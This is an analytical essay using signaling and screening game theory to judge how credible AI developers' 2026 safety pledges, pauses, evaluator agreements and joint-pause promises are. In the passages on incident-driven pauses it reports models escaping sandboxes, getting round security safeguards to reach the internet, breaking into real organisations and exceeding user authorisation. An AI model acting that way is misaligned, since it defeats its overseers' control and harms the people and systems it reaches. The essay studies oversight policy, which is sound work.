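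This was part of his case for removing the promise. He also thought Anthropic could not reach the upper levels, because they would have required it to protect its models from state-backed hackers within about two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing, perhaps for years. In his view, a unilateral pause in the political climate of 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told the press that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

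Karnofsky preferred ambitious but achievable goals, along with published reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. He had some evidence that such goals work. Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, required teams across the company to cooperate, and he believes it would have been weaker without a policy that named it as a goal.

Zvi accepts some of this. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change before it had to act on the promise. But he objects that Anthropic knew people were relying on the promise, and he thinks it should face consequences for breaking it even if breaking it was right. He points out that people's anger was the means of enforcing the promise, yet Karnofsky treated that anger as another reason to stop making such commitments.

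Zvi is right about the incentives. If observers excuse every broken promise that has a good explanation, the penalty for breaking one falls towards zero, and unwilling developers can make promises as freely as willing ones. Karnofsky's arguments may well show that Anthropic chose the better policy for 2026, but they don't restore the credibility of the next pledge. He conceded that regulators might now dismiss companies' statements about safety as empty talk.

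Anthropic's removal of the promise is only moderate evidence against its willingness, because a willing developer could have had all of Karnofsky's reasons. If six in ten willing developers and nine in ten unwilling ones would have dropped the promise in these circumstances, the observer who had gone by the text moves from 0.36 to about 0.27, slightly below the starting point of 0.3. The observer who had trusted the staff should also end up at about 0.27, but after a larger correction. For this observer, the removal also shows that the promise was easier to break than the staff had implied, so unwilling developers would have made it more often than the observer had assumed.

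The commercial penalty seems to have been small. Nine months later, Anthropic held the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The greater loss may have been the trust of safety researchers, some of whom had joined the company partly because of the policy, but nobody has measured that.

Patell and Guest describe two problems that help explain why the promise failed as a signal. First, the stakes can grow. A penalty that looks heavy when a promise is made may be trivial compared with what the promiser can later gain by breaking it, and a leading position in the AI industry was worth far more in 2026 than in 2023. Second, the sender's type can change, because the people in charge change or the same people come to want different things. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the promise. In Spence's model, a sender's type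 is fixed, so an observer who used the model in 2023 could have been right about Anthropic at the time and still wrong about how it would act in 2026.

The episode shows fairly clearly that Anthropic will not accept an automatic pause that applies to it alone and depends on thresholds it set years earlier. Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. The episode is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a law that binds everyone, and version 3.0 still contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Karnofsky said he would want governments to enforce if they had the will.

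### Pausing after an incident

A pause should be better evidence of willingness than a promise to pause, because a company that has stopped work has already accepted at least some of the losses involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in. In September, an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *The AI Pause That Should Change the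 Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, attributed that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

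All of these decisions followed an incident or a worrying test result, which makes them hard to interpret. In the earlier example, a pause costs 14 in revenue and the willing developer values the safety work at 8. After a break-in, a second one could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If a pause saves either developer 6 by making a second break-in less likely, its net cost falls to 0 for the willing developer and 8 for the unwilling one. Both are below the 10 that a good reputation is worth, so both developers pause.

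The same goes for the shelved model. OpenAI reportedly found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. A business that lets an AI agent use its email and accounts would object to that even if it had never considered catastrophic risk. Most firms withhold faulty products, whether or not they are willing to accept external constraints.

OpenAI may also have lost less than it appeared to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of the company's Astra model had left it short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage can use at least some of the chips it frees from training to serve waiting customers. Siddiqui also reported that, at a staff meeting, Altman had discussed a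 joint pause with rival laboratories. Such a pause would have eased the shortage without letting anyone else get ahead.

However, OpenAI described the September pause as harmful to its competitive position, and its competitors continued their work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI could have fixed the fault and kept training everything else, as software companies usually do after a security failure, but it stopped work on most of its capable models. An unwilling company would have had less reason to go that far.

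If 95 per cent of willing developers and 70 per cent of unwilling ones would have paused after such an incident, the pause raises the probability that the developer is willing from 0.3 to about 0.37. Staying paused after the fault is repaired is much stronger evidence, because a developer that only wants to avoid the next scandal will resume as soon as the repair is done. If a third of willing developers and 5 per cent of unwilling ones would stay paused for months after the repair, a pause that long would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.74. To use this test, an observer would need to know when the repair was finished, and only the company knows that.

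### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time "primarily" to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Business Standard reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it.

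If that is accurate, it rules out the most obvious selfish explanation. Amodei also presented the decision, along with several other measures, as "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt, and he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi finds that claim partly true. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

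Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also lists measures other than the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also planned to try waiting 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable.

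The transfers may be the best evidence here. Good engineers are scarce, the company loses their other work every month, and more than a hundred people know whether the transfers happened. In CSET's terms this is an installment cost, although Anthropic can end it by moving everyone back.

The delay itself is harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

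That last point supports Anthropic's credibility more than Tech Trenches intends. Shareholders can sue a company that lies in its prospectus, so the earlier disclosure is good evidence that the delay is real, as Tech Trenches accepts. An essay by the chief executive would have been weaker evidence.

The market's reaction is less useful. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement and concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The Business Times puts the rise at more than 10 per cent during the day, after a fall the week before. But an index provider was adding the stock that day, which obliged some funds to buy it, and if the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, the share price should have reflected it before the essay came out. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing.

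Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it risked losing about half of it. But the company kept selling its products. It released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and a delay in pretraining only affects products that would have arrived months later. A reputation for responsibility may also have been unusually valuable to a newly listed company that month, and an unwilling developer would give up more for a larger reward.

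Staff pressure is another possible motive, because a delay might have kept some worried employees from resigning. The company would then have acted selfishly, but an observer could still learn from the delay, because a developer whose staff can force one will behave more cautiously in future, whatever its executives want.

On balance, the November delay is somewhat better evidence than the pauses that followed incidents. In April, Zvi promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week November delay is the closest Anthropic has come since then. Most people would probably not call six weeks extended, but Anthropic said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by January.

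A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They cited the September pause and its cost, and asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Grande (2026) noted that the leaders of both companies used their own voluntary pauses to support their calls for tighter rules.

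The pauses make those calls somewhat more credible, because a company that complains about the burden of going slowly is easier to believe if it has gone slowly. But the request also shows how the two companies would like that burden to be shared. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself, while Amodei wants a law that would impose 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. If he is sincere about the law, Anthropic would accept a wait at least four times as long when its rivals have to wait too.

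Both companies also kept control of their pauses. Anthropic will decide in January whether its security is good enough to start pretraining, and no outsider can overrule it. A developer that cared about safety but hated outside interference could have done everything that Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, and so could one that hoped to persuade Congress that no law was necessary. To show that it would accept an external constraint, a developer would have to let somebody else decide when training resumes, for example by signing a contract that gives an evaluator that decision. Such a contract would be a much greater burden for a company that meant to restart on its own schedule than for one that trusted the evaluator's judgement.

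## Offers designed to separate willing from unwilling developers

Instead of waiting for a developer to volunteer such a contract, a proposer can draft one with terms that a willing company would accept and an unwilling one would refuse, and see who signs. Economists call this screening. The proposer moves first, even though it is the side that lacks information, and learns from which offer each developer takes. This reverses the order in costly signaling, where the developer first acts, by pausing or publishing a policy, and the proposer then interprets what it did.

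Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how a choice of offers can separate insurance customers by risk in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). An insurer can't see which drivers are careless. If it sells everyone the same policy at an average price, careless drivers pay too little for their risk and careful drivers pay too much. It can instead sell two policies, one with full cover at a high price and a cheaper one that leaves the driver to pay much of any loss. Careless drivers buy full cover because they expect to claim more often, while careful drivers accept less cover for the lower price. The insurer can then infer from each driver's choice whether they are careless.

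Careful drivers are worse off under this arrangement. They would like full cover at a price that reflects their low risk, but no insurer can sell it to them without careless drivers buying it too. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competition can make such markets unstable. If every insurer sold the same policy to all drivers, a rival could attract the careful ones by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, and when careless drivers are rare there may be no stable set of policies. Rivals are less of a problem for a legislature, because a company that wants to sell in its territory has to obey its laws, though the company can threaten to sell elsewhere.

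### The conditions for a working menu

Suppose a regulator offers packages that each combine a level of strictness with a reward, such as less paperwork, protection from some lawsuits or eligibility for government contracts. A developer's payoff is:

payoff = reward − burden × strictness

A developer's burden is how much it loses from one unit of strictness. A willing developer loses less because it values some of the safety that the constraint brings.

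The regulator designs package A for willing developers and package B for unwilling ones. Let r(A) and s(A) be the reward and strictness of package A, and r(B) and s(B) those of package B. Let w be a willing developer's burden and u an unwilling one's. The participation conditions require each developer to do at least as well with its own package as by refusing everything, which pays 0:

r(A) − w × s(A) ≥ 0

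r(B) − u × s(B) ≥ 0

The incentive-compatibility conditions require each developer to do at least as well with its own package as with the one designed for the other type:

r(A) − w × s(A) ≥ r(B) − w × s(B)

r(B) − u × s(B) ≥ r(A) − u × s(A)

For example, suppose the burden is 1 for the willing developer and 3 for the unwilling one. Package A has a strictness of 5 and a reward of 8, and package B has a strictness of 1 and a reward of 3.5.

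| Developer | Package A | Package B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 8 − 5 = 3 | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0 |
| Unwilling | 8 − 15 = −7 | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 0 |

The willing developer takes A and the unwilling one takes B, so the regulator learns which is which. If the regulator raises A's reward to 17, perhaps to bring more companies under the strict rules, the willing developer earns 12 from A. The unwilling one earns 2 from A, which is better than the 0.5 it would get from B, so both take A. The higher reward buys more safety, but the regulator can no longer infer that a company under the strict rules is willing.

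Moving from B to A adds 4 units of strictness, which increases the willing developer's burden by 4 and the unwilling one's by 12. The menu separates them if A's reward exceeds B's by between 4 and 12, so with B's reward at 3.5, A's has to be between 7.5 and 15.5. This range leaves plenty of room for error only because the two burdens are far apart. If the unwilling developer's burden were 1.2 per unit of strictness, A's reward would have to be between 7.5 and 8.3, and a regulator that misjudged the reward by 1 could easily see both developers choose the same package.

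Package A would separate the two types even without B, since the unwilling developer would refuse it. But that developer would then be under no constraint, whereas with B it accepts at least a mild one. The drawback is that B also tempts the willing developer, so the reward for accepting A has to be 7.5, when 5 would be enough if A were the only offer.

### The European Union's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a real menu of options. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) in the EU. The code describes one way to meet those duties, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

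The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency chapter commits a company to documenting its model on a standard form, so that regulators and firms building on the model can learn how it works. The copyright chapter commits a company to respecting website owners' machine-readable refusals when it collects training data, and to taking steps against output that infringes copyright. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under this chapter, a signatory must write a safety framework, assess severe risks before releasing a model, report its assessment and any serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and in most cases use independent evaluators.

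The reward for signing is mostly legal certainty. The Commission said that signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and that it would focus on whether they followed the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. This matters more now than in 2025 because the Act allows the Commission, from August 2026, to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

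When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller firms had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed any part of the code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing from the list, though a company may be absent without having decided against signing, and companies can join later.

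Meta and xAI gave different reasons. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would badly harm innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. Google also warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, but it signed all three chapters.

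Offering the chapters separately made the responses more informative. If the Commission had required developers to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI would probably have refused, and its refusal would have looked much like Meta's. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter also shows that Meta could have done the same, so a dislike of the copyright rules can't explain why Meta turned down the whole code.

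However, the refusal doesn't show that Meta rejected external constraints as such. In the worked menu, a developer that refuses is free of any constraint, but a company that refuses the code is still bound by the Act. Meta declined the Commission's preferred way of complying, and a company that expected to comply more cheaply in its own way would do the same. Part of the code's burden is also unrelated to willingness. At the time, Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and a company can't easily monitor or withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. Mistral weakens this explanation, since it also gave away models and still signed everything, even though its chief executive had joined other European executives that month in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act. But Mistral is French and has more to gain from good relations with European governments, so signing probably benefited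 it more.

Signing the code reveals little about how willing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are to accept constraints. They had already published safety frameworks and would have had to obey the Act anyway, so signing brought them a useful legal benefit for only modestly stricter requirements. An unwilling company in their position would also have had good reason to sign, just as the unwilling developer takes package A when its reward rises to 17.

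### One pledge and two sets of terms

Huamani and Chan reported that the outside evaluators Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 were to have "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and laptops. Nobody had written a menu of offers or even a contract. A few days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to employees. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

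Each company therefore settled its own terms with the evaluators. Because the two had made nearly the same pledge, the terms they later agreed to are better evidence of their willingness to accept external constraints than the pledges.

The main evaluator in both cases is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that met at least some of these terms.

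A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. METR may have persuaded the company, or Anthropic may have given way because the dispute was becoming public. Either way, the published terms are more generous than those Anthropic first asked for, so someone who saw only the announcement would have overestimated how readily the company agreed.

#### Access

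Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the company's agreement with METR as the start of employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

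OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. It gives each of them what a particular evaluation requires, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different points in training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

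METR's role offers the clearest comparison because the same evaluator works with both companies. At Anthropic, METR can assess the company's risks, incidents and practices in general. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR had also preliminarily agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. This work is useful, and the largest run is a sensible place to look for problems, but METR would have no general right to investigate problems elsewhere in the company.

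The rules about talking to staff differ even more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter the employees evaluators most need to hear from, since someone who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to ask the company for permission to talk about it.

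#### Duration

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements later. Amodei proposed ongoing access, which Anthropic compared to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. An evaluator with a fixed term can miss whatever happens after it leaves, and a company can put off an awkward decision for four months more easily than indefinitely. A short trial is still a reasonable way to start, so the four months will count against OpenAI only if it doesn't renew or extend the work.

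#### Publication and redaction

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo plans two reports and may explain how any redactions affect what readers can conclude from the reports.

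Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against publishing office gossip as fact, but a true account from an employee may never appear if no document supports it.

Anthropic's more generous terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval before they publish. A fair comparison of the two companies has to include these partners, and SecureBio seems to have less freedom to publish than Apollo.

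### What Anthropic removed

METR's two reports about Anthropic, published on 5 November, show how much a developer can redact without preventing an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. The reports came from an earlier arrangement, under which METR analysed the company's internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August and interviewed employees. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the reports, a much broader right than it has under the October terms.

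Several of METR's conclusions were unwelcome. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

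These findings appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when a company that couldn't tolerate outside criticism would have had strong reason to avoid it. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers lacked much of what they would need to check METR's conclusions.

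McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, but both willing and unwilling developers could make it, so the redactions themselves are weak evidence of which type Anthropic is.

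They do limit what outsiders can learn from a favourable report. Before the reports came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify that a company is safe. Companies rarely make claims about risk that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. If she is right, an evaluator's verdict is partly judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence behind it to be able to disagree.

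The first report by METR's embedded team will show whether the October terms are really narrower. Information about what makes research faster might not count as a detail of model architecture. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to leave it in the report or stretch the category to cover it. If Anthropic stretched the category, METR could say so publicly.

### Whether OpenAI kept its word

OpenAI's critics mostly judge its agreements against Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said evaluators need to talk to staff because staff tell them what they are missing. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages.

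Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. He had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had since fired him and two other safety employees. He may hold a grudge, but he also knows better than most people what those evaluators needed.

Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but should also say clearly that it hasn't done what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator, so the agreements plausibly satisfy it. A company that wanted people to forget a stronger promise would naturally cite the weaker one.

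OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for judging safety claims.

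The reply is reasonable as a defence of a pilot, but the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the terms. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier. It may have been easier for Anthropic to open up to one organisation than for OpenAI to open up to four. California also sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, over what the state called a loss of control of the company's systems. A company that expects to be in court has a reason to be careful about what employees tell outsiders, however willing it is to accept constraints.

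The worked menu helps show how much the shortfall reveals. Suppose employee-like access has a strictness of 5 and the narrower agreements 1. Altman's company received its goodwill in September, before anyone had seen the terms, so by November it had only the burden left to weigh. Choosing the narrower agreements reduces the burden by 4 for a willing developer and by 12 for an unwilling one. If the penalty for falling short, in bad publicity and lost trust, is 8, only an unwilling developer does it, but if the penalty is 3, both do.

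Falling short probably did OpenAI little harm. It angered safety researchers, but few of OpenAI's customers will ever ask whether an assessor can read Slack. Suppose, then, that half of willing developers and 80% of unwilling ones would have fallen short in OpenAI's position. The shortfall lowers the probability that OpenAI is willing from 0.3 to about 0.21. OpenAI could reverse this modest change by giving the next group of assessors the access that Altman described.

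Anthropic's agreement should also count for less as evidence of willingness. Amodei had proposed the idea himself and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so breaking the promise would have embarrassed Anthropic more than it embarrassed OpenAI. An unwilling company in that position might have kept its word too. The terms are still better evidence than Amodei's essay, because six outsiders can now notice if the company does something it would rather hide.

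Both companies also chose their own evaluators, which worries some of the experts Reuters consulted. Promising access would not make up for choosing a lenient evaluator. METR is fairly reassuring because it accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as a paid contractor. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

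Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor that reports mainly to the developer's own researchers does little to show whether the developer would accept a constraint from outside.

### The other developers

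Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised less. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that they agreed to independent evaluation when they signed the White House Accord, but a yearly visit from an auditor would satisfy that commitment. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. A pilot shows that a company will let outsiders examine something once, on terms agreed in advance, but it is weak evidence that the company would give them a permanent office.

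A proposer could learn more by sending all of these companies the same two contracts, modelled on Anthropic's terms with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo, and attaching a larger benefit to the broader one. Each company now writes its own offer, so an observer can't tell whether a narrow agreement reflects low tolerance for constraints or just a lawyer's first draft. If a company could choose either contract and took the narrow one, that would be stronger evidence of low tolerance.

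Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's wider plan. He argued that a few powerful companies from one country, protected by an antitrust waiver, would end up agreeing on the standards for everyone. Cohere signed the EU's code in 2025, which suggests that Gomez objects more to competitors writing the rules than to having rules, although his argument may still be a smaller rival's excuse for avoiding oversight. This inference is tentative because the code's demanding safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so a company without such a model gives up little by signing.

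## Promises to stop if competitors stop

Each agreement with evaluators binds one company, but the companies say they would accept much more if their rivals had to as well. When asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and every country joined, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. A developer would give that answer if it badly wanted a joint pause or if it felt sure it would never have to take part in one.

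### Three types of developer

Suppose two rival developers each choose whether to pause or race. The table shows how much three types of developer value each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| Type | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The rows correspond to three standard games: the assurance game (also called the stag hunt), the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. The assurance type likes a joint pause best, perhaps because it thinks that even the winner of a race could lose everything. The dilemma type also prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but its first choice is to race while its rival pauses. The deadlock type prefers a joint race to a joint pause, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or expects to win.

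If a developer is sure that its rival will race, pausing is worth 0 to it and racing is worth 2 or 3, so all three types race. Each type is therefore equally likely to refuse to pause alone, and the refusal doesn't help distinguish them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma. That may be right, but companies that refuse to stop alone could also be in an assurance game or in deadlock.

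Only the assurance type's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If it puts that probability at p, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so pausing is better when p is above two thirds. For the dilemma type, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p at any probability. For the deadlock type, racing is always worth 3 more than pausing.

A two-thirds threshold is hard to meet. If two assurance types were each 60 per cent confident that the other would stop, both would keep racing even though both would prefer that both stop, and an outsider could not tell them from two deadlock types. The threshold is harder to meet with more rivals. If a developer has three rivals and each will pause with probability 0.85, independently of the others, the chance that all three pause is only 0.61.

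### What each offer reveals

A proposer learns more by offering an enforceable joint pause, in which neither developer can race while the other stops, so each compares only a joint pause with a joint race. The assurance and dilemma types gain 2 from the pause and accept, while the deadlock type loses 1 and refuses. Suppose an observer initially considers the three types equally likely and, to allow for mistakes, assumes the assurance and dilemma types accept with probability 0.9 and the deadlock type with probability 0.1. An acceptance lowers the probability that the developer is the deadlock type to about 0.05, and a refusal raises it to about 0.82.

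An unenforced joint promise is much less informative at first, because all three types may make it. The deadlock type gets its best outcome if the rival believes the promise and stops. If the rival keeps its promise, the assurance type keeps its own too, because it gets 4 by doing so and 3 by breaking it. The dilemma type gets 5 by breaking its promise and 4 by keeping it. The observer can therefore identify the assurance type eventually, but only by giving the other types a chance to cheat.

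Even two assurance types may have trouble convincing each other. Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that in this kind of game, a player who intends to race still does better if the other pauses (3 instead of 2). That player would therefore promise to pause too, so in theory the promise is uninformative. Gary Charness tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that promises to cooperate helped considerably when players made them before choosing their moves. This is encouraging, but people playing for small sums have less reason to cheat than companies competing for the AI market.

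Both the assurance type and the dilemma type will sign a joint pause, but the proposer needs to know which it faces when it writes the enforcement terms. The assurance type only needs good information about what its rival is doing. The dilemma type gains 1 by secretly racing during a joint pause, so to deter it, the chance of catching it multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten. A deadlock type prefers to stay outside the agreement, so heavier penalties won't persuade it to sign. It would need compensation or a law that left it no choice.

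### The expected cost of a conditional promise

The expected loss from promising to stop if others stop is the chance that they stop, multiplied by the loss from complying. Suppose a deadlock type would lose 100 units in a joint pause and gains 5 units of goodwill by promising to join one. It will make the promise if it thinks the chance of a joint pause is below 5 per cent. The assurance and dilemma types would gain from a joint pause, so they promise sincerely whatever the chance. The promise therefore distinguishes them from the deadlock type only when the deadlock type puts that chance above 5 per cent.

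A developer can lower the chance that it will have to pause by requiring more parties to agree. Suppose a pause requires the consent of five other companies and two governments, and each will consent with probability 0.6. If their decisions are independent, all seven consent with probability about 0.03, so the promise lowers the deadlock type's expected payoff by only about 3 units, and it makes the promise. If the pause requires the consent of only two rivals, the probability is 0.36 and the expected loss is 36 units, so the deadlock type does not make the promise. In practice the decisions are not independent, because each party is more likely to agree once others have, but a promise conditional on two competitors is still much better evidence than one conditional on the whole world.

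A company can also undermine its own condition by calling for common rules in public while lobbying against them in private. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of doing this for years and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. A joint pause would be hard to enforce without outside checks, although opposing an audit bill is not the same as opposing a pause.

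Finally, a developer that would lose little by breaking its promise can avoid the larger loss from complying. If the deadlock type would lose 20 units by breaking the promise and 100 by pausing, it would break the promise. The promise is therefore worth making whenever the chance that competitors stop is below 25 per cent.

### Making the condition easier to meet

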